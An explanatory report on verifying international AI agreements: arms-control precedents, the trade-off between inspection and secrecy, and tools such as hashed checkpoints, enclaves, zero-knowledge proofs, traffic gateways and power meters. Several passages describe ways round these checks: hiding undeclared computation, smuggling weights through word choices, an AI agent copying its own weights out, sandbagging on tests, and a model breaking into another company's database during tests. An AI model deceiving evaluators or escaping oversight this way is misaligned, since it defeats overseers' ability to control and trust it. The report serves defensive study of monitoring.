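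In the example, the left side is 8.92 if inspectors learn nothing useful, and M can rise by 1.2 before the left side reaches 10. If the other state loses whatever the monitor gains from leaked information, the outcome depends on how much the monitor gains with each improvement in detection.

| Monitor's gain in a conflict per extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe to allow | Is a deal possible? |
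|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 30% | 70% | Yes, between these levels |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | Only at exactly this level |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34% | No |

The minimum rises down the table because a monitor that could profit from a conflict demands a larger share of the deal, which leaves less to reward the other state for restraint. In the last row, any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much to be safe.

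In the model, only leakage can make every inspection deal impossible. If inspectors learn nothing except whether the state is arming, some level of openness always makes a deal possible, however quickly one side could arm and however slowly the other would respond. Without a deal, a state in the model refuses inspectors even when everyone knows it is arming, because keeping them out protects it in a conflict.

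### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

American officials largely missed this motive in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went there to confirm that the country had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Watching from outside was not enough. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

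The places inspectors most needed to see were also the ones Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

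In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the obstruction happened at sites of this kind, and officials in Washington took it as evidence of hidden weapons. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's motives, but the claim about the war is less certain. The United States was trying to remove him, and a clean report might not have changed that. The evidence that thorough inspection was practical comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion had overthrown the government.

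Between the world wars, Britain mainly wanted to hide its military weakness from inspectors. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that they might discover that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage that was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, and ministers also worried that inspections would show France how little the guarantee was worth. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

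The great powers therefore did not agree to limit armies or air forces, which a country could expand quickly by drawing on conscripts, civilian mechanics and commercial aircraft factories. They did limit large warships, in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, because a battleship took years to build and foreign spies could easily see it under construction. Allied supervisors in Germany had shown in the 1920s that intrusive inspection of land and air forces was technically possible, but Germany had lost a war and could not refuse.

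The Cold War produced the most detailed records. In 1951 the CIA was already comparing how much "collateral" information each superpower would gain from inspections, meaning anything inspectors learned beyond what they had come to check. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials had also privately decided not to allow inspections at some of their own production plants, because inspectors might learn about warhead design. The SALT I agreement of 1972 covered similar weapons, but by then satellites could count missile silos, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

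The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the missiles it banned travelled on launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. As agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast-cereal factory to inspection.

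A narrower solution worked better at a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's exit that measured the second stage, which was enough to tell them apart without opening the canister. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

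The change had political as well as engineering causes. By 1986 Soviet political leaders had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence. When the head of the General Staff warned that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, the politicians outvoted him. This complicates the test of the theory, because Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was from what leaders believed at the time, and one leadership can see danger in an inspection that the next considers merely embarrassing. Their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off clearly arose in the largest arms races, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending it caused.

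### Limiting what outsiders can already see

A treaty that relies on satellites and spies avoids the trade-off between verification and secrecy because it gives the other side no new access, so most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could watch from outside. But negotiators then choose limits that these methods can check. Satellites could detect launchers but not missiles, so SALT I limited silos and submarines.

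Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Soviet negotiators called compulsory inspections espionage, and a secret American paper of the same year concluded that they mainly feared giving away targets. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than figures from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

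The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Governments negotiated for years over a protocol to add inspections. Daley attributes its failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. According to historians cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia mainly to protect its own defensive programme, even though it had discovered an enormous Soviet weapons programme and was not sure that all of it had gone.

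New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let inspectors count a missile's warheads without learning their technical characteristics. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the host opened the front end of the missile and draped a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count the bumps. Inspectors visited only sites that the host had declared, and the two countries relied on satellites and other intelligence to find secret ones. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, notes that no binding transparency arrangement between the two countries has replaced it.

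### Telling military from civilian uses

Warheads are easier to inspect than fermenters for two reasons, which *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats separately. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. States need closer monitoring to catch cheating when those uses are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one thing can learn about many others.

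Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies on both measures. Several changed category over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements faced few obstacles. | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements worked, with intrusive inspections or narrow limits. |
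| **Many uses** | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Agreements relied on outside observation or restricted inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention. |

They call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone". Space technology entered it during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both superpowers had come to depend on satellites for ordinary military and commercial work. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions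 would disclose too much.

This framework also changes the explanation for SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown visibly different. Satellites improved and missiles became easier to recognise in the same few years, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much each change contributed.

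Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military would be hidden in its code, and because so many weapons and products will use AI, access to the code would expose far more than the treaty required. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, but admit that violations would then become apparent only after the damage was done. That is a serious weakness if the harm is an AI system that people cannot bring back under control.

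Their pessimism applies most directly to agreements that ban military AI and permit civilian AI. A rule against autonomous risk need not make that distinction, since a civilian model can escape control as easily as a military one. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the interwar period could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and used spies to check compliance, but they would have lost the use of those vehicles. A limit on all very large training runs would likewise be easier to verify than a limit on military runs alone, but any civilian benefits from those runs would be lost.

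### Choosing what to reveal

States sometimes disclose military secrets without any treaty. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), examine when this benefits them. A secret weapon cannot impress a rival or reassure an ally, but a rival that learns about it may find a countermeasure. They argue that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. A state with a substitute presumably loses less if the rival finds a countermeasure.

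Their main case is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War. As submarines and the means of hunting them changed, both superpowers had to keep reconsidering what to reveal. In *Article Review 145*, a review of their work, Holmes (2020) points out that the choice is rarely all or nothing. A navy can reveal that it can sink ships at a certain distance while hiding how the missile works. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate another danger, the spread of technology that a state has disclosed.

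AI developers can follow Holmes's recommendation by demonstrating a powerful model without publishing its weights or training methods. Details of safeguards are riskier to release, since they also help attackers. Developers will therefore tend to advertise strengths and keep quiet about weaknesses, as the Admiralty did. But someone assessing autonomous risk most needs to know about the weaknesses, so voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for inspection.

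### Better monitoring as better spying

Daley applies these lessons to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow the other to monitor it. The agreement is meant to give warning, so neither country would have to stop training. Daley thinks it plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because otherwise the country in the lead would have little reason to give up the advantage of surprise.

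A monitor might want to see chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training work. The same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. An analyst who combined even bare totals with power use, satellite images and hiring records could work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and AI makes this kind of analysis easier.

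Daley describes a feedback loop. A country that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more intrusive access and revives the original fear. Something similar happened with the test ban. A large enough underground cavity can muffle a nuclear explosion, though nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of the ban assumed the conditions that would make cheating easiest and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as decisive.

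Daley concludes that a better monitor can leave less room for agreement. Under Coe and Vaynman's model, this would happen only if the monitor increased leakage proportionally more than detection. If a new tool doubled both the extra detection and the leakage from a given amount of access, the balance between them would stay the same, and inspectors could do the same job with half the access.

As Daley points out, a rival can store today's inspection data and analyse it years later with better systems, so the same records may reveal more secrets over time. But detecting a forbidden training run is useful only if it happens before someone has trained and copied the model. The inspected country also has to plan for the worst its rival might infer.

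By contrast, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that better tools for monitoring from outside, without permission, make agreements more likely because they let states limit more activities without inspectors. This should partly apply to AI, since large data centres and their power supplies are visible industrial sites. But satellite images will not show what the chips inside are training, so a monitor needs the other side's cooperation to find that out.

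Vaynman's test for tools that do require permission is "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected state must be able to confirm that a device collects only what the two sides agreed on. To prove this, the monitor may have to reveal how its own sensor works. Daley wants AI monitoring to meet a similar standard, but concedes that nobody knows whether it could do so against a determined state.

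### Baker's case for preparation

Baker is more optimistic. He considers only agreements on training that needs large numbers of specialised chips, and argues that preparation could reduce the main difficulties to ones that nuclear arms control has overcome. Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, so there is precedent for states that hesitate to disclose where their data centres are. States have also accepted inspectors and cameras near sensitive uranium centrifuges, despite their reluctance to have inspectors close to secrets.

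Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind, whether for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting arsenals or banning tests, but few states are known to have seriously tested those systems by cheating. The weaker system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used before the late 1990s concentrated on declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Governments gave the agency stronger powers after discovering in 1991 that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting.

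Baker infers that governments should set up an incomplete system for AI early, with powers they can extend when the political will appears. The nuclear system had about two decades to improve between its first comprehensive agreements and the discovery in Iraq. Governments may have less time with AI, and the first serious failure could be harder to survive than Iraq's programme, which inspectors missed until a war exposed it.

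The IAEA's record is also some evidence that an international body can keep secrets. The agency says it has had no substantiated case of disclosing confidential inspection data since 1970. Coe and Vaynman suggest that such a third party could avoid the trade-off altogether if both sides trusted it. But a powerful member can easily destroy that trust, as the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq showed.

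The weakest point in Baker's comparison is that the nuclear precedents come from a technology with few uses. Vaynman and Volpe think states tolerated nuclear inspectors for this reason, since a tour of a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but raised no military concern beyond the nuclear programme. A large data centre, by contrast, might serve commercial customers, weapons designers and intelligence analysts in the same week.

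Arms control is a much better precedent for inspections that check the size of an AI project than for inspections that check its safety. New START inspectors needed to count warheads, and they could do so while the warheads were covered. Inspectors could also count chips and declared training runs. But judging whether a model would evade its developer's control requires evidence about its behaviour, and gathering that evidence exposes far more secrets.

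Baker's optimism depends on new methods for checking chips without exposing the data and software on them, and he calls the preparations "tall orders". He and Daley disagree mainly about whether engineers can develop such methods. Daley acknowledges recent progress in measuring and reducing leakage on six narrow verification tasks, but a working treaty would have to protect secrets across many such tasks at once, against a state trying to learn them.

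## Tools for checking AI development without seeing its secrets

Engineers working on AI verification want to ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. They want an inspector to be able to confirm one fact, such as "no undeclared training run took place here", while learning almost nothing about the weights, training data, code or customers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into four tasks. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, inspectors must account for everything that known data centres did, and confirm that no others exist.

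Suppose two rival states agree to declare every training run above a certain size and to test each resulting model before anyone deploys it widely. A developer in one state declares a run of 90 days on 20,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. The other state wants to confirm that the run happened as declared, that the model passed its tests, and that nobody trained a second model in secret.

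Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence that could answer these questions. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement by itself. But Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. States could set up the human layers sooner, but how well these work depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are.

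### Sealing the records, then choosing what to check

The developer begins by creating records that it cannot alter later. During the training run, it saves the model's state at regular intervals, say 10,000 times, or about every 13 minutes. Each time, it also saves the data and settings for the segment of training that follows. It then computes a hash of each file, a short string that works as a fingerprint, and gives the inspectors only the hashes. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash or work out the contents from the hash.

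After the run, the inspectors pick some segments at random. The developer produces the files, which must match the hashes. A computer then repeats each segment from its saved state and compares the result with the next saved state. If the developer invented a segment to hide the use of chips for something else, the two will not match.

In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training, the developer commits to its evidence before anyone generates the random numbers that select which segments to check. If the developer knew the selection first, it could forge the evidence for all the other segments. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes splitting the draw among several parties, because a developer that drew the sample could cherry-pick, and a lone auditor might collude with the developer.

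Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If 1% of the 10,000 segments are false, repeating 300 chosen at random will find at least one false segment about 95% of the time, and would take 54 days on 1,000 chips. But if only 0.1% are false, the same confidence requires repeating about 2,600 segments, or a quarter of the run. A developer that altered a single segment, perhaps to train in a behaviour it wanted to hide, would have a 97% chance of escaping a check of 300.

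Repeating an honest computation can also give slightly different results, because different chips round numbers differently. If inspectors allow for small discrepancies, a cheat can hide things within that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tries to remove the need for a tolerance in inference (running a finished model) by making repeats match to the last digit.

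The method's main drawback is that it exposes a lot to whoever does the repeating. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a prototype for checking a contractor that adapts a model for a client, shows the auditor the saved states and batches of data, and therefore the model's weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses a chain of sealed records to establish whether a particular item was in the training data, but its inspector needs at least the final model. This would be far too much access to give a rival state's inspectors, so the repeat has to take place somewhere they cannot look.

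### Somewhere private to repeat the work

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program that ran. NVIDIA's H100 has this feature, known as confidential computing. The developer could load the sampled files into an enclave, where an agreed program would repeat the segment and release only "match" or "no match".

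The same arrangement could be used to test the finished model. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the developer sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted secret questions to the same enclave. This keeps the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to answer them.

Both sides have to trust the chip's maker and the agreed program. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an attestation is evidence that certain code ran, not that the code enforced the right disclosure rules. A program that released part of the model's weights along with "match" would get an equally valid signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that confidential computing on AI chips still needs research and development before regulators could rely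 on it.

Trusting a chip maker may be reasonable between companies in one country, but probably not between the United States and China. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a design that doesn't require this trust. Each side brings its own computers to a site with no outside connection. Both sets of computers repeat the sampled work, simple devices compare the answers, and only a result in an agreed format leaves the site. A rigged computer's answers would differ from those of the honest one. A rigged computer could still be used to smuggle secrets out, so the site also needs guards, controlled exits for data, and wiped memory.

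In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a larger version that combines a data centre both states have examined with single-purpose verification hardware in the data centres under inspection. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same chips for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work. But nobody has built such a system, and the forecast depends on two rival states agreeing that they have examined a data centre thoroughly enough.

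Even a perfectly sealed site reveals some information through its answers. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) quantifies this for a different task, in which an AI auditor inside an enclave reads private code and answers an outsider's questions about it. The system limits the number of questions so that a hostile questioner can extract only about 80 bits per session. In tests with deliberately mismatched code, it correctly distinguished compliant from non-compliant material.

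Eighty bits can hold the answers to 80 yes-or-no questions. That is too little to convey any useful part of a model's weights, but a single answer could reveal whether a company uses a particular training method, which might be the secret it most wants to keep. The limit applies to each session separately, so inspectors who came back every week would learn more. When the auditor is a leading commercial model rather than a small one that fits in the enclave, some of the private material also goes to that model's provider.

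### Proving a result without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof would make the private site unnecessary. It is a mathematical method that lets someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. The developer could prove that a model with a given hash produced a given answer, and the inspectors could check the proof on an ordinary computer without having the weights. They would need to trust the mathematics and the software, but not a chip maker or guards.

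The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. *TensorCommitments* (2026) compares methods on a model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, that takes about 10 seconds to produce an answer. An earlier system, zkLLM, needs 803 seconds to prove that the answer is genuine. If the same ratio held for training, proving the 90-day run would take almost 20 years on similar hardware. The paper's own method takes under a tenth of a second but detects 96% of attacks, compared with all of them for the full proof.

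Other shortcuts give up some secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to every intermediate number in a calculation and reveals only a few along randomly chosen paths, but those numbers can include parts of the model. The paper also lacks a general proof that a cheat could not pass the checks. Even a full zero-knowledge system reveals some information by design. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists the length of a model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its answers and the dates of model updates among the things an observer can still learn. A rival could use the update dates to track how quickly a developer improves its models.

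A valid proof can also fail to show what inspectors need to know. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites work showing that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computation. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback that could replace the guarded site if they mature. Proofs of sampled segments would become practical sooner than proofs of whole runs.

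### Recording everything that crosses the wire

Everything so far checks work that the developer has put on the record. The same data centre might also have trained a second model and simply left it out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would catch the results on their way out. They propose fitting a gateway to every cable between the data centre and the outside world:

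1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet where a sender could hide a message, such as padding and port numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code.
2. The random numbers used for overwriting come from both sides. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines them, so neither side controls the result.
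3. A processor computes hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspectors through an optical fibre.
4. A passive splitter divides the light in that fibre and gives the developer a copy, which lets it confirm that only hashes are leaving.
5. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. The developer must produce the matching data at a private site and show that declared work accounts for it.

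Each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, so the design needs no processor that both trust. It relies on optics and on guards who make sure that no other cable or transmitter exists. Checking a sample of records takes much less work here than in training, because the records are short and numerous. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however many millions of records there are.

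The largest remaining gap is in the AI's own answers, because a developer could encode a message by choosing among the many ways a model can phrase a reply. If checks that rerun the work have to allow for rounding differences, about 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) can get through. In a busy cluster of 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a kilobit a day. Requiring reruns to match exactly would close the gap in the answers, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes exact reruns possible and reportedly slows a large model very little.

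Nobody has tested the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Even a perfect gateway would not stop a secret model from running inside the building, because it examines only what leaves and does not limit hidden messages coming in. Taps on the cables between chips, which Baker and colleagues include in their second layer, could record the work itself. But they would capture far more sensitive data, and engineers have not yet found a way to show from that data that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

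The gateway is also useful for autonomous risk, though treaty designers did not mainly have this use in mind. An AI agent that copied its own weights to an outside server would have to send them through the same cables. This would give the developer a record that the agent could not easily edit, but inspectors who sample afterwards might find the copy too late.

### What a power meter can rule out

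A power meter is attractive because every calculation uses energy and the meter is separate from the chips and software that the developer controls. If the 20,000 chips drew more power than the declared run needed, something else was running. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much undeclared computation a developer could still hide from a perfectly accurate meter.

Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computing consistent with the readings, as a fraction of all the computing the machine could have done in the same period using the declared number format. A β of 0 means nothing could be hidden, while a β of 1 means the readings are consistent with hidden work equal to the machine's full capacity in that format.

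Energy measurements can miss hidden calculations because calculations vary in how much energy they use. On NVIDIA's A100, an older chip, an operation in a common 16-bit format takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, largely depending on the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros uses little energy because few of the chip's switches have to flip. A developer can run its declared work at the low end of this range, but inspectors have to allow for the high end, which leaves up to 1.09 picojoules of unexplained energy per operation. A hidden operation in a simpler 8-bit format can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could hide about two others.

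Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. The energy limit on hidden work is about 2.14h + 0.26, including an allowance for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. Hidden work also has to fit in the remaining time, and because 8-bit operations run twice as fast, this limit is 2(1 − h). As declared work increases, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls, so a cheat can hide the most work where the two limits meet, at h = 0.42, where β = 1.16.

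This figure is an upper bound that gives the cheat the best of everything at once. To see what was achievable, Kimpson and colleagues ran honest and cheating schedules that used the same total energy, and hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case lies between these numbers, so a meter by itself offers weak protection. Additional knowledge narrows the bound:

| What inspectors have established | β |
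|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it under known operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads measured in the laboratory | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was loaded and running throughout, never cold | 0.059 |

The improvement in the second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method of finding this out is ready for use. Without that knowledge, repeating the work leaves β at about 1. The third row relies on an unmeasured assumption that a cheat does the sort of calculation a real model needs, though this is reasonable for a secret training run. All the figures come from single A100 chips, measured with each chip's own energy counter. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole data centre, where a developer could also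 choose how to spread the work among thousands of chips.

An antenna beside the rack might read the clock. But Kimpson and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers worked out a model's architecture from the magnetic field around a chip. The antenna that would make the power reading useful might therefore also collect the kind of secret that the power meter was chosen to avoid. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses detailed measurements of the current entering a newer chip, the H200, to check what kind of work it is doing. Any signal that detailed might also reveal secrets.

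### Reaching a verdict

By the end, the inspectors would have a list of hashes, the outcomes of 300 repeated segments, checks on a sample of traffic, power readings and a set of test scores, all obtained without seeing the weights. If everything agreed, they could report that this data centre had carried out the declared run, that they had found no sign of another, and that the model had passed the tests.

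A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If repeats of honestly reported work failed to match once in 10,000 attempts, 300 checks would produce a false alarm in about 3% of runs. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even very rare errors would come up constantly. If a state treated every mismatch as a violation, it would soon destroy the agreement. It couldn't excuse them all either, because cheats could then blame their mismatches on errors.

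Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and agreeing on steps for investigating any other errors. Each step would reveal a little more of the developer's secrets. A rival that wanted to see more would have a reason to dispute results, so the two states would also have to agree on what justifies moving to the next step.

### Chips that nobody declared

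The verdict covers one data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine whether inspectors could find a data centre that a state had left off its list, and how the answer changes with the centre's size. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
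| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, out of proportion to the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

Data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. This threshold is based on a single open analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

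Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could therefore confirm every detail of the declared run, which used 20,000 chips, and still not rule out a secret run of the same size elsewhere in the country.

Tracking chips from the factory would shrink this problem over time, because very few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to track. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Technical tools in declared data centres don't help to find these, so the search relies mainly on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. This search exposes fewer of honest developers' secrets than any other part of the system.

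Limits on research would be even harder to verify. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power, so a treaty that limits only chips becomes weaker every year. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. About half of those innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

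Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier would eventually need enough chips to be noticed. Scher also lists 28 mechanisms that could help, though several are meant to discourage violations rather than detect them. Many of the 28 involve examining people and documents instead of computers, through search warrants, resident auditors and interviews. These would bring inspectors much closer to algorithmic secrets than hashes or power readings do. Having an AI review a company's code and report only signs of banned research would partly address this problem, but it is unclear who would check the AI.

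Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills that make them worth monitoring. That number is manageable, but it will matter less as AI systems do more of the research, because copies of a program are much easier to hide than people.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

Critics of these schemes can object that the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, since a large model may be harmless and a smaller one that uses newer methods may be dangerous. Baker and colleagues accept much of this. They write that proving a training run stayed below a limit leaves open whether the limit addresses the risk. Cankaya goes further and argues that computing totals are too coarse to catch a determined cheat, so his system records each piece of work separately.

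The objection is strongest against rules that use computing power to decide which models are safe, and weaker when a large run only triggers closer examination, as it does for the developer here, whose model has to pass tests. Verification tools can then help show that the model tested is the one customers are using. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm this. Matching hashes of the tested and deployed models' weights, checked in a secure enclave or with a cryptographic proof, would confirm it without revealing the model.

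But an enclave can only certify the score a model got, and the score may be misleading. Harack and colleagues count sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, among the open problems of evaluation. The system would not detect sandbagging, because the hashes would still match at every stage. The tools also cannot establish whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in ordinary use, or whether staff would notice and stop it if it did not.

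*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses a related limit, using the example of an AI that designs drugs. Checking some claims about a molecule requires a laboratory experiment, and known results limit how short a proof can be when the claim depends on such outside information. Deciding whether an agent acted recklessly also takes judgement and experiment. Somebody has to choose what to test, read what the model did and follow up whatever looks odd.

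Anthropic's four break-ins, which all began as authorised tests, show that verifying declared computing work can be very different from checking what a model does. An inspector could have confirmed that declared models had run declared work on declared chips, and reported full compliance, while a model was inside another company's database. Traffic records might have preserved the evidence, but people had to read the transcripts to understand what had happened.

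## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Researchers can test how much of a model an auditor needs to see. In an experiment called an auditing game, they plant a fault in a model, keep it secret from an auditor, and vary what the auditor may use to find it. Because they know what the fault is, they can count how often auditors find it.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can expose |
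|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Send prompts and read replies | The abilities of an unreleased model |
| Written reasoning | Read what the model writes on its way to an answer | Research plans and training methods |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples and see what changes | Ways around the safeguards |
| Activations and weights | Read or alter the numbers inside the model as it runs | The model's design and, at worst, the weights |
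| Training data | Search what the model learned from | Methods of choosing and filtering data |
| Staff and documents | Read internal test reports and question the people who wrote them | Known weak points in safeguards |

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call the access in the first two rows black-box. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens the internals completely. They grade information about the model and the time allowed separately.

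*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument that auditors need to do more than question a model and read its answers. In restating it, Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, explain that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so finding nothing may only mean that the auditor did not try the right one. Fine-tuning and internal access offer ways to find a hidden ability without guessing what triggers it.

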